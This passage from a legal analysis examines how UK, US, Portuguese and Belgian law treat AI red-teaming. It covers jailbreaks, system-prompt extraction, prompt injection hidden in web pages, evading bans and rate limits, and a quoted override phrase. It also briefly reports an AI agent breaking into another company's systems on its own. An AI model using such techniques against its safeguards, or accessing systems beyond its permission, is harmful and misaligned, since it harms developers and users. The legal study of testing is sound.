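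She would, however, have a purpose defence that does not depend on authorisation. It protects a person who did the act "for the purposes of the prevention, detection or investigation of crime", anywhere in the world. The wording does not limit the defence to the police. An academic who adapts a model to warn its developer could plausibly say that she was preventing crime. She would have to prove it, which in English law normally means showing that it is more likely than not. Without dated notes, a written plan and prompt disclosure to the developer, her case would be weaker, as Matthews's was.

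Members of the intelligence agencies and people working with Ofcom, the communications regulator, have separate defences for acts done as part of their official functions. Someone who is sent a generator without asking for it has a defence to possession if she does not keep it for an unreasonable time. Directors and managers can be personally liable if their organisation commits the offence with their consent or connivance, so a cautious university might refuse to let the academic begin.

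The offence does not yet seem to be in force. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* brought section 111 into force automatically two months after the Act passed, but section 72 needs separate regulations, and Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own dates for their versions. On 25 August 2026 the official text still marked the offence as prospective. Powell's *MOJ circular* of 9 November, which covers newly commenced parts of the Act, does not list it, though ministers could have brought it into force separately. Until the offence is in force, it is a crime to use a specialised generator to make the images, but not merely to possess one.

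### The older defences

A tester without authorisation has to rely on defences that Parliament wrote before image generators existed. Which defences apply depends on what she does with the image.

| What the tester does | Main statute in England and Wales | What she would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a realistic image of a child | Protection of Children Act 1978 | That making it was *necessary* to prevent, detect or investigate crime |
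| Shows or sends it to someone | Protection of Children Act 1978 | That she had a legitimate reason |
| Keeps it | Criminal Justice Act 1988 | That she had a legitimate reason |
| Keeps an illegal drawing or cartoon | Coroners and Justice Act 2009 | That she had a legitimate reason |
| Adapts or keeps an image-generator, once section 72 begins | Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended | That she acted *for the purposes of* preventing, detecting or investigating crime |

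"Legitimate reason" is the more generous test. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a lecturer at Bristol University said that he had indecent photographs of children because he was studying them. The High Court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason but told courts to be sceptical and to ask whether the accused was a genuine researcher who had no alternative to possessing such material. This differs from Matthews's case, in which American judges refused to let him put his reason to a jury, although he might have lost on the facts in England too.

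A legitimate reason does not give a tester a defence to *making* an image, the most serious of these offences, which carries up to ten years in prison. Courts have interpreted "making" broadly to include deliberately downloading or saving a copy. Deliberately generating an image with an AI model almost certainly counts too.

Parliament added the defence for making images in 2003, largely because police officers and computer technicians who copied evidence were technically committing the offence. They work with images that already exist, whereas a red-teamer creates new ones and must persuade a court that this was necessary. She would probably fail if she could have learned the same thing from lawful substitutes, or by making five images instead of five hundred.

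If the Home Office meant that every test is unlawful, it was overstating things a little, and "significant legal risk" is a better description. A developer who tests its own model before release, makes as few images as possible and deletes them quickly has a respectable argument that making them was necessary to prevent crime. But few company lawyers would approve a project on that basis when the offence is making child abuse images.

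Once section 72 comes into force, an independent tester could have a good defence for adapting a model so that it can make abuse images, but a much weaker one for asking it to make a single image to check that the adaptation worked. This odd result comes from the difference between "necessary" and "for the purposes of".

### Journalists and academics

Neither section 111 nor the older law has a defence written for journalists or academics. But in 2019, Parliament added one to section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A person who has such information for journalism or academic research has a reasonable excuse.

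Someone could object that the cases differ, because a bomb manual does no harm until somebody follows it, while a picture of a real child wrongs the child as soon as it exists. The objection is weaker for an invented child, but British law treats realistic images of real and invented children the same way.

Without such a defence, a reporter depends heavily on the prosecutor's discretion. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any case about indecent images of children, and the guidelines for media cases would allow prosecutors to consider the reporter's motive. If she were convicted, the judge could also consider her motive and, with no minimum sentence, could be very lenient. But an adult convicted of making images of children under sixteen normally goes on the sex offenders register, whatever her motive.

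### The same test by a charity and a reporter

Suppose the regulations exist and a child-protection charity is authorised under them. The charity may make up to fifty illegal images in each test, on a locked machine, and must delete them within a month. A company has just released an image generator as a phone app. The charity's analyst opens an account and enters two hundred requests in the coded language that offenders use. The app refuses most requests but produces twelve realistic abuse images that do not appear to depict real children.

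The analyst has a defence to making and possessing the twelve illegal images, and almost certainly to showing a colleague the results. She should be careful about sending the images to the developer, because its staff may not be authorised to receive them. Sending the wording of the requests instead would be safer. If the developer responds by banning her account, section 111 does not help her.

Suppose a newspaper reporter enters the same two hundred requests, gets the same twelve images, keeps them on a locked machine and deletes them within a month. She has done no more harm than the analyst. She can defend keeping the images by saying she needed evidence for her story, which may well be a legitimate reason. But to defend making them, she has to prove that it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

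A prosecutor would ask why she did not stop after the first picture, which had already shown that the safeguards could fail. She could answer that one picture might be a fluke and that the company would have dismissed it. The prosecutor could also say that her purpose was to publish a story, even if the story might prevent crimes. Her strongest reply today would be that nobody else could lawfully run the test. Once the charity is authorised, she can no longer say that, because she could have taken her suspicions to the charity. The new defence may therefore leave unauthorised testers slightly worse off.

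Going to the charity would also be the sensible course. Its analyst could run the test, and the reporter could publish the number of failures without possessing a picture. The reporter would still need the charity to agree, and the Home Secretary's conditions would have to allow the charity to tell her what it found.

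## Making a chatbot misbehave: US hacking and copyright law

Possessing a chatbot's output is usually legal in the United States, even if the output is racist or explains how to make a bomb. A tester's legal risk therefore depends on how she got the chatbot to produce it.

Suppose a researcher opens an ordinary account with a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers. The terms of service forbid users from bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. She rewords her prompts until it ranks invented job applicants by race, explains how to build an explosive device, or reveals the developer's confidential instructions. She has not stolen a password or tampered with the developer's code. Two federal laws might still apply: the CFAA and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works.

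In 2024 OpenAI told a federal court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use, according to *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024). OpenAI made the accusation while defending itself against the newspaper's copyright claim, and was not suing over the prompts.

### The two access tests

The CFAA's main offence is to access a computer intentionally "without authorization", or to "exceed authorized access", and so obtain information from it. When Congress passed the original law in 1984, a House report compared the conduct to breaking and entering. The law now covers practically every computer with an internet connection, including the servers that run a chatbot.

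The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has distinguished between outside and inside hackers. A stranger who uses a stolen password has access without authorisation. An employee with her own login exceeds her authorised access if she uses it to get into files that are closed to her. A researcher with a chatbot account is more like the employee. Prosecutors must prove that the access was intentional, but not that she wanted to do any harm. (It is harder to say who intended the access if an AI agent breaks in by itself, as Ballard Spahr (2026) report that OpenAI's models did to the company Hugging Face.)

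For years courts disagreed about employees who opened files they were entitled to see, but for a purpose their employer had forbidden. Four federal appeals courts thought this could exceed authorised access, but at least two disagreed. Under the four courts' reading, a website owner could arguably make almost anything a federal crime by prohibiting it in the terms of service. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing an AI service in ways its terms prohibited might by itself break the law, and that the risk depended on which court heard the case.

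### Fake job applicants

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to know whether hiring websites such as LinkedIn and Monster ranked candidates differently by race, gender or age. They planned to post fake jobs, create fake applicant profiles and compare the rankings. They would label each posting and profile as fake so that nobody wasted time on it. But the sites' terms banned false information and fake accounts. In June 2016 the two joined a lawsuit arguing that prosecuting them for this would violate their freedom of speech.

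The government replied that the plaintiffs had no reason to fear prosecution, and pointed to guidance that discouraged such cases. John Lynch, who ran the Justice Department's computer-crime section, did not expect a prosecution but testified that one was not "impossible". Judge John Bates held that non-binding guidance did not remove the threat of prosecution, quoting an earlier remark that the Constitution does not leave people "at the mercy of noblesse oblige".

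In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under either access test. Terms of service are long, they often change and few people read them, so they do not give fair warning of what is criminal. Letting them define the offence, he wrote, would risk turning "each webmaster into his own legislature". He also relied on the rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused.

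In his view, access is "without authorization" only if someone bypasses an *authentication gate*, such as a password check, which confirms that the user is the person entitled to enter. Wilson and Mislove would not bypass a gate, because they would log in with their own test accounts and pay any fees.

The ruling was very good news for people who test AI systems for bias, but it had limits. Bates said breaking the terms might still lead to civil liability. He did not decide whether a researcher could use a real firm's details to get past a check. He dismissed the case after concluding that the plans were legal, so the researchers had no court order to protect them. Even their lawyers, at the ACLU of D.C., describe the ruling as just one judge's opinion.

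### The corrupt policeman

The Supreme Court took up the subject the following year in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. He had used his valid login to search a police database in return for money from a man who was helping the FBI. His department allowed searches only for police work, so prosecutors said he had exceeded his authorised access.

The Court disagreed by six votes to three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren was entitled to get the information, and the majority said the provision does not cover people with "improper motives" for obtaining what is already available to them (quoted in IPWatchdog, 2021). Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it.

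The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who broke a rule about using a computer. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the government cited the Justice Department's charging policy as a safeguard, but that the Court was not persuaded.

Motive was as irrelevant to Van Buren's guilt as it had been to Stead's, but this time the rule helped the accused. Van Buren had a corrupt reason for his search, but he did not commit the offence because he was entitled to access the information. By the same logic, a tester with an admirable reason commits the offence if she knowingly enters part of a system that is closed to her.

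The Court left open whether a gate has to be technical or whether the wording of a contract can also close one. Bates's answer seems better, since treating contract terms as gates would bring back most of the problems that worried the majority, but other courts do not have to follow him.

### The areas of a chatbot

Barrett's examples of separate areas on a computer were files, folders and databases. A chatbot is harder to divide up. Albert and colleagues explain that a user's prompt typically goes through a filter that rejects forbidden requests. Software then adds the developer's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, before the model receives it. Another filter checks the model's answer. Although the user types into a single box, her words affect what all the other parts do.

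Parts of the *Van Buren* opinion suggest that a person must enter a closed area to violate the federal hacking law. On that reading, a tester who types a clever prompt into the box the developer provided has not entered one. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret, which may be wrong but is not breaking in.

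Elsewhere the Court wrote of *obtaining* information from areas that are "off limits". On that reading, what matters is where the information was kept, not how the tester reached it. Private training data might then be off limits even if the model repeats it in an ordinary reply. Albert and colleagues conclude that there is a reasonable case for liability, including for good-faith tests, but that courts could also read the Act more narrowly. The law professor Ido Kilovaty argued more firmly in Lawfare in 2024 that manipulating an AI in this way is a form of cyber crime.

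The best argument for liability is probably the comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form and gets back records that the site was not supposed to show. Orin Kerr, the law professor whose idea of an authentication gate Bates adopted, considers SQL injection illegal because it goes against the form's intended function. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, also starts from this comparison. But a search form is meant to receive only search terms, while a chatbot is meant to receive any sentence a user writes, so it is much less clear that a manipulative sentence is the wrong kind of input.

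The kind of output should also matter more than Albert and colleagues allow. They analyse prompts that produce bomb-making instructions together with prompts that extract private data, but the Court spoke of information *located* in a closed area. A system prompt fits that description fairly well, because the developer has stored it and keeps it secret. A biased ranking of invented applicants did not exist until the model wrote it, so it is hard to say which area it came from. Instructions for an explosive are more like the ranking, because the model composes them from what it learned in training, much of which was public.

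Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or an email for somebody else's chatbot to read. An innocent user then unknowingly carries out the access. *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that, on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody here has exceeded their authorised access. A researcher can avoid involving other people in such a test by hiding the text on a private page and using only her own account to read it.

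In 2024, Albert and colleagues found little case law on claims about prompts in plain English. The closest case they found was from 2008, when Boston's transit authority went to court over a talk that MIT students planned to give on riding the subway for free. The authority argued that giving the talk would unlawfully transmit information that could damage its computers. The judge indicated at a hearing that this stretched the Act too far, but the parties settled before he explained his reasoning in an opinion.

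A tester could build on that case by arguing that the First Amendment protects an English sentence such as "ignore your instructions". Albert and colleagues think courts may be more receptive to this than they have been to similar arguments about computer code. But a prompt, like code, also makes a machine do something, and courts have allowed more regulation of code for that reason.

### Damage and loss

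A tester with a valid account can still commit a separate CFAA offence if she knowingly sends a command, code or information and intentionally causes damage to a computer. *Damage* means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Courts generally do not count disclosure of a secret alone as damage, so a tester who only reads the chatbot's answers should be safe from this charge.

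Damage need not be permanent, however. In a civil case about a union's campaign against the building company Pulte Homes, a federal appeals court held that a flood of calls and emails could be damage because it reduced the company's ability to use its own systems. A researcher would take a similar risk if she sent so many automated prompts that other customers could not use a chatbot, or if she corrupted a model so that it gave other people false answers. If she had an account, lack of intent would be a good defence, because the CFAA's offences of reckless and accidental damage apply only to people who had no authorisation to access the computer at all.

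A company that sues must also show harm, usually a loss of at least $5,000. The cost of investigating an incident can count, so a developer that paid consultants to study a jailbreak might reach that figure quickly. But the Supreme Court suggested in *Van Buren* that the loss must come from technological harm, such as corrupted files, so embarrassment over a racist answer would not be enough.

### What the 2022 policy covers

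The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research is part of the Justice Manual, its handbook for federal prosecutors. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that the policy protects people only if they intended to do such research and did it. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If the section advises against the charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second most senior official, and in some cases get approval before going ahead (announcement reprinted in Legal News, 2022). A prosecutor with a weak case against a researcher would probably drop it at that point.

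The definition of good faith covers only research into a "security flaw or vulnerability". Someone who shows that a chatbot leaks its system prompt, or another customer's messages, has a good claim to have found one. A jailbreak that produces bomb-making instructions is more debatable, though one could fairly call a safeguard that fails under attack a security flaw. Bias is the hardest to fit within the definition, because a chatbot that ranks black applicants lower may do so without anyone attacking it, and may be working as its developer designed it. The definition mentions *safety* only in describing how a researcher must use her results.

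The policy does not change the offence, so a tester whom prosecutors charged anyway could not use it as a defence. It also does not affect civil claims under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* stresses, so a developer could sue a tester whom no federal prosecutor would charge. State prosecutors do not have to follow the policy either, and California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, has a very similar hacking law.

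### The petition for a copyright exemption

Copyright law may apply to chatbots because software is often a copyright work, and section 1201 makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to one. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the U.S. Copyright Office. Good-faith security research already has an exemption.

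In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, supported him, as did two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy. They wanted the exemption to cover research into other harmful output, such as sexual images and copyright infringement. A group of academics including Longpre also supported the petition, and the supporters settled on the term "AI trustworthiness research". They said that the security exemption might not cover someone who manipulated a model into discriminating by race.

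The opponents were an association of app developers, a coalition of copyright owners, and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The licensing bodies feared that an exemption for anything containing AI would let people break the protection on players and televisions. That was a reasonable objection to the draft, but narrower wording would have met it. The opponents' stronger argument, as it turned out, was that the real obstacle to this research was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to waive.

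Lynch, still head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section, wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into whether AI is safe and trustworthy. Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, the Register, agreed that the research was valuable but recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full that October.

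### Why the refusal helped testers

Perlmutter's main reason was that the researchers did not seem to be breaking section 1201. They had described three barriers to their work, and she considered each one.

Many AI services require an account. Perlmutter accepted that a password system is an access control and that hacking it could violate section 1201. But most trial courts have held that a person who enters valid login details does not circumvent anything, even without permission to use them. One of the supporters' examples was the artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyright material. Midjourney banned him, and he opened two more accounts to finish the work. Perlmutter did not consider opening the new accounts to be circumvention.

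A tester who comes back under a new name after a personal ban could be hacking. The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that a person can break the CFAA by accessing a computer after the owner has explicitly revoked permission, and Bates left open what effect a letter ordering someone to stay away would have. The banned tester is therefore in a weaker position than one who has merely ignored the terms.

Services also limit how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who programs her software to wait between requests complies with the limit, and Perlmutter noted that OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this. She also doubted that switching between internet addresses to avoid a limit was circumvention, though she had little evidence on the point.

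The third barrier was the chatbot's safeguards, including its filters, hidden instructions and safety training. In the legal sense, a lock requires something, such as a password, before it gives access. Perlmutter found that these safeguards do not work that way, because an almost infinite variety of prompts gets through them. A jailbreak prompt may defeat their purpose, but the evidence did not show that the system processes it differently from any other prompt. She took a similar view of retraining a model through the developer's own interface, partly because studies had found that harmless retraining can accidentally weaken safeguards.

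The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the petition. It agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but not about jailbreaks that extract a system prompt. NTIA argued that extracting the prompt is circumvention if the developer trained the model not to reveal it. Perlmutter's reply was short, and a court could well side with NTIA.

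She also found no example of a project that section 1201 had stopped. One study had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. The study did not mention any fear of being sued. She thought granting an exemption might even do harm by implying that testing without one was illegal.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called Perlmutter's reasoning good news, and it probably is. If a developer sued a tester under section 1201, the tester could quote the government's own copyright experts in defence. But a judge is free to disagree with the Register's opinion, whereas an exemption would have settled the matter. Perlmutter also considered only the methods that the exemption's supporters had described, on systems that run on a company's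 servers.

The next decision is due in October 2027. If the Copyright Office keeps to its last timetable, it will have begun taking petitions in the summer of 2026. Perlmutter invited researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 had harmed their work. They would need better evidence, such as a threatening letter that cites the section. She also suggested that Congress might want to act, and NTIA has since agreed that section 1201 is ill-suited to settling fundamental policy on new technologies.

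### Which tests are risky

The table assumes that the output is legal and that the tester does not have the developer's permission.

| What the tester does | Risk under the CFAA | Risk under section 1201 | Does the 2022 policy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks questions that reveal bias, from her own account | Low | Low | Probably not |
| Rewords prompts to get dangerous instructions | Fairly low, but unsettled | Low | Arguably |
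| Extracts hidden instructions | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Uncertain | Low | Only if she is looking for a security flaw |
| Overloads the service on purpose | High | Low | Unlikely, because she must try to avoid harm |
| Gets in with a password she has cracked | High | High | Only if she is looking for a security flaw and tries to avoid harm |

A tester who lies about her identity may also face accusations of fraud. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) finds that false identities are common in audits of AI systems and in several other kinds of computer research. It argues that the usual advice about hacking law, copyright and terms of service does not address the fraud risk. A researcher who pays for her account and deceives nobody out of money has a good answer to most accusations of fraud, but a ruling like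 *Sandvig* would not provide it.

Bias testers have less protection than security testers, though they usually need less. Wilson and Mislove could do their whole study without bypassing any access restrictions. The weaker protection matters when a bias tester has to do something riskier. Suppose a researcher finds that a hiring chatbot marks women down, and she extracts its system prompt to see whether the developer's instructions are the cause. A security researcher might extract the same text to show that it can leak. Only the security researcher is clearly covered by the Justice Department's policy, even though both did the same thing to the same company.

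The reasons for this are not especially good. Companies have been threatening security researchers for decades, so officials have had a long time to work out rules for them. A security flaw is also easier to define. The disc bodies complained that the purposes of "trustworthiness" research were practically unlimited, and people do disagree about which answers are biased, whereas hardly anyone defends a leak of customers' messages. But a rule could be limited to discrimination that civil rights law already prohibits, which is what Wilson and Mislove were looking for.

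NTIA proposed treating a biased output as a "security flaw" under the existing copyright exemption. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to widen that exemption. The change would not have helped independent testers of hosted chatbots much, because the exemption requires a researcher to work on a device she has lawfully acquired or with the permission of the system's owner, and these testers have neither.

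## Statutes that excuse uninvited security testing

The American charging policy protects a tester only while prosecutors choose to follow it. Portugal and Belgium have put similar protection into their criminal law, so a tester can rely on it in court. Unlike Britain's Crime and Policing Act, their laws do not require an official to select the tester beforehand.

Her purpose matters under both laws. But anyone caught accessing someone else's computer without permission has an obvious reason to claim a good purpose, so both laws also set conditions on what she does during the access and afterwards.

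### Portugal's conditions

The Portuguese Assembly of the Republic's *Law No. 109/2009 of September 15, 2009 (Cybercrime Law)* made it a crime to enter a computer system without permission. Judges had sometimes considered the reason for an intrusion. In a ruling published by jurisprudencia.pt, a man had read a woman's email to control her, and the court treated his purely personal motive as part of what made the access illegitimate. A researcher could have argued that an intrusion in the public interest was different, but could not have counted on a court to agree.

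The government changed the law while implementing NIS2, an EU directive on cyber-security. It published Decree-Law 125/2025 on 4 December 2025, and the decree took effect on 3 April 2026, according to Garrigues' *new legal framework for cibersecurity*, a law firm's guide. The new provision has the title "Acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity". Woolslayer (2025), in *A Safer Future for Security Research*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* describe its conditions, all of which a tester must meet:

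1. She acts only to find vulnerabilities and so improve security.
2. She does not seek improper financial gain.
3. She does no more than her purpose requires.
4. She does not interrupt the system, delete or damage data, copy data without permission, or otherwise harm the people and organisations affected.
5. She does not flood the system with traffic, trick people into helping her, steal passwords or install malicious software.
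6. She reports the vulnerability immediately to the system's owner, the holder of any data involved and the national cyber-security authority.
7. She respects data protection law, keeps what she finds confidential and deletes any data within ten days of the owner fixing the flaw.

(Infosecurity Magazine names the data protection regulator in place of the cyber-security authority, but Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* agrees with Woolslayer.)

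A good motive is therefore necessary but not enough. A tester who tricks a receptionist into revealing a password has used a forbidden method, even if she wants to protect a hospital's patients. The rule on gain could also catch people few would call criminals, such as a freelancer who hopes the owner will hire her.

### Belgium's version

Belgium's first such rules took effect in February 2023, and a law of 26 April 2024 replaced them. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), the national authority, says the protection is open to any person or organisation acting "without fraudulent or malicious intent". This test is looser than Portugal's because it rules out bad purposes but doesn't require security to be the only purpose. The freelancer would probably pass it, provided she did not demand money for her silence.

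The tester must send a short notice to the CCB and the system's owner within 24 hours of finding the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. She may do only what is necessary and proportionate to show that the flaw exists, and she may not publish it without the CCB's consent.

Valéry Vander Geeten, a legal officer at the CCB, considered the original Belgian policy the most comprehensive in the EU. In The Daily Swig's *New legal protections for security researchers*, he contrasted it with the Netherlands, where prosecutors only indicate that they will not charge ethical hackers, and Lithuania, where the protection covers only critical infrastructure. He was describing his own employer's policy, but a statute does protect researchers more firmly than the Dutch approach.

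The publication rule is harder to defend. The programme of WHY2025 (2025), a Dutch hacker camp, lists a talk by one of the people who started the Dutch government's disclosure policy. He said that after he noticed a flaw in a website, a foreign government threatened to revoke his permission to discuss a whole class of flaws in public. Researchers normally give the owner time to repair a flaw and then publish, partly because the prospect of publication makes owners hurry. In Belgium an official can remove that pressure by refusing permission to publish. Secrecy makes sense until the owner has repaired the flaw, but it is hard to see why a tester should need permission after that.

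### Proving good faith

Suppose a hospital discovers that a stranger has been inside its appointment system, and she tells the police she was looking for flaws. Criminal courts in Portugal and Belgium generally have to acquit if a real doubt remains, so she probably needs only to give a credible account, which the prosecutor must then disprove. In England, once the offence of possessing an image-generator is in force, a tester charged with it would have to prove her purpose herself.

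The conditions about conduct matter so much because prosecutors can rarely disprove a state of mind directly. Stead created evidence of his good faith in advance by telling a solicitor and an archbishop what he was going to do. A tester under Portuguese or Belgian law supplies most of hers afterwards, by reporting quickly, asking for nothing and deleting the data. Her evidence is better in one respect, because a thief or blackmailer could easily announce a noble plan but would lose the profit by telling the owner about the flaw.

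Prompt reporting is still imperfect evidence of purpose. A would-be blackmailer who loses his nerve and reports the flaw within a day looks like an honest tester. He does not meet the condition about purpose, but nobody may be able to prove it. An honest Belgian researcher who spends four days making sure that the flaw is real has missed both deadlines. Denying the researcher protection seems worse than excusing the blackmailer, because in the blackmailer's case the hospital at least learns about the flaw and loses nothing.

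If her test crashed the appointment system for an hour despite reasonable care, she appears to lose Portugal's exemption altogether, because one of its conditions is that the test caused no disruption. She would probably not be guilty of computer sabotage, since she did not intend the crash, but she could again face punishment for entering the system. Whether a careful tester is a criminal could therefore depend on whether her test happens to cause a disruption.

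Belgian law also forbids testers to affect a system's availability. A court there might forgive an accident during an otherwise proportionate test, but this is uncertain. DLA Piper (2023) listed the meanings of "necessary" and "proportionate" and the position on civil liability as grey areas in the first version of the law. Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law* describes the current law as protecting testers against criminal prosecution, so the hospital could presumably still sue over the lost hour.

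### What system owners fear

Before the Portuguese plan became law, Joana Bernardo of the law firm VdA warned that it could encourage unauthorised intrusions, create legal uncertainty and make it harder to hold anyone liable for damage. Her colleague Inês Antas de Barros accepted that organisations benefit when strangers report flaws, but VdA quotes her as saying that courts should interpret the provision cautiously.

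*Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime* (2025), by the law firm ECIJA, noted that a hacker who gets into a law firm or clinic may see files protected by professional secrecy, without the clients' or patients' consent. It also pointed out that Portuguese law normally requires a judge to approve intrusions on private communications, and asked whether ethical hackers should have to be certified or officially registered.

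The objection about damage is the easiest to answer, because a tester who causes damage loses the exemption. The conditions on copying, confidentiality and deletion partly protect patients, though a stranger has still seen their records. A register would reassure owners, but it would exclude people who find flaws by accident.

Woolslayer answers the general worry by arguing that legal uncertainty discourages research and slows reporting, which leaves everyone less safe. His employer, HackerOne, runs reporting programmes for companies and so would benefit from more of them, but his argument, though limited, is sound. Criminals ignore bans on uninvited testing, so these bans mainly deter people who would have reported what they found.

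That does not fully answer Bernardo's point about encouragement. When an alarm goes off, a hospital's technicians cannot tell whether the intruder is friendly, so they have to treat the intrusion as an attack. The hospital pays for that response even if the tester breaks nothing. If Portuguese courts counted this cost as harm, the exemption would rarely protect a tester whom the owner noticed; otherwise, owners will have to pay for responding to tests they did not request.

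### Britain's promised defence

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no comparable defence. The Record reported that the Home Office had nonetheless invited hackers to report flaws in its systems, without payment, while warning them not to "break any applicable law or regulations". A cautious researcher would want to know whether the invitation amounted to permission before accepting it.

Campaigners have been asking for reform since January 2020, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly. The Home Office's *Review of the Computer Misuse Act 1990* (2023) consulted on new powers for the police and left defences for later work. On 3 December 2025, the security minister Dan Jarvis told a Financial Times conference that the government had heard the criticisms. CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025) quotes him saying a statutory defence would protect researchers "as long as they meet certain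 safeguards".

He was less forthcoming in Parliament. He said only, in a written answer of 3 February, that the review of the Act was continuing and would consider how to support legitimate researchers (Parallel Parliament, *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, 2026). Three weeks later, MPs debated amendments to a bill on the security of network and information systems (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). One would have required a review of whether the Act helps or hinders the protection of critical infrastructure. Another, from the Conservative Ben Spencer, would have given ministers twelve months to review the need for a defence, but neither amendment would have created one.

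Zukas (2026), in *Britain Is Finally Giving Security Researchers the Legal Cover*, reports that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, promised to reform the Act through a National Security Bill. Steelwise's *The Computer Misuse Act fix that isn't* describes a consensus among practitioners that the proposed defence is so narrow that it would protect almost nobody. No such defence appears to have become law by early December 2026, so an uninvited tester in Britain should assume that she has none.

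The CyberUp Campaign wants protection for vulnerability research and for threat intelligence, which can involve examining the computers that criminals use for their attacks. Threat intelligence is harder to fit into a law on the Portuguese model, which requires prompt reporting of flaws, because researchers can't reasonably be expected to report them to the criminals they are investigating. Written evidence to the UK Parliament cites a 2023 survey in which 71% of threat intelligence researchers worried about breaking the Act inadvertently. Prosecutions of such researchers seem to be rare, however.

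The same evidence proposes a different kind of solution, which is to change the definition of unauthorised access to exclude cases where the person reasonably believed that the owner would have consented. Because prosecutors must prove that access was unauthorised, they would have to disprove such a belief, and the tester would not need to prove a defence. This test is close to the question that Lopes never put to Stead's jury, which was whether Stead believed that the girl's father had agreed.

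A defence based on reasonable belief that the owner would have consented suits a researcher who finds a hospital's records exposed, because almost any hospital would want to know. A tester could not easily use it if the owner had made its objection clear, for example in terms that forbid what she did, however useful her findings were to the public. The proposal also covers only access, so the separate offence of impairing a computer would need a matching change to protect someone whose test went wrong.

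### Would these laws protect an AI red-teamer?

Legislators wrote the Portuguese and Belgian laws with conventional hacking in mind. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot through her own account needs their protection only if a court treats the jailbreak as unauthorised access, or if she also gets into the servers behind the chatbot.

A chatbot hosted on a developer's servers should count as an information system. The model by itself is only a file of numbers, but the servers that run it should fit the Portuguese cybercrime law's definition of a computer system, which includes any device that runs a program to process data. Belgian law covers flaws in any "ICT service or product" and, according to Mondaq, the organisation need not be regulated under NIS2, so a small AI start-up would be covered as well as a power company.

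Location is a bigger obstacle. The CCB describes the Belgian protection as applying to systems located in Belgium, and many of the best-known chatbots run mainly on servers elsewhere. Mondaq also warns testers to watch for foreign laws. A researcher in Belgium or Portugal who broke into an American developer's servers could still face charges under the CFAA.

Whether a harmful answer counts as a vulnerability depends on the EU definition that Belgium adopted from NIS2, which covers a weakness or flaw in a product or service that a "cyber threat" can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat as anything that could damage or disrupt systems or otherwise harm their users or other people. A chatbot that reveals one customer's messages to another plainly has a vulnerability. One that an attacker can manipulate into explaining how to build a bomb probably has one too, because the attacker exploits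 a weakness in its safeguards and other people may get hurt.

Testing for bias is much harder to fit under the Portuguese law, as it is under the American policy. A tester looking for bias would also struggle to meet the law's condition about purpose, because she wants to expose discrimination and has no particular interest in cyber-security.

Several of Portugal's other conditions fit AI testing badly:

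- Testers often jailbreak a chatbot by lying to it or appealing to its sympathy, which resembles the "social engineering" that the law forbids. The term normally means deceiving *people*, and a court should keep to that meaning, but the point is open.
- A researcher who checks whether a chatbot leaks private messages succeeds only when it shows her some. She may then have broken the condition about personal data by getting the result she was testing for.
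- The ten days for deleting data run from the repair of the flaw. Developers often make a jailbreak less reliable without eliminating it, so it may be unclear when, or whether, the ten days begin.

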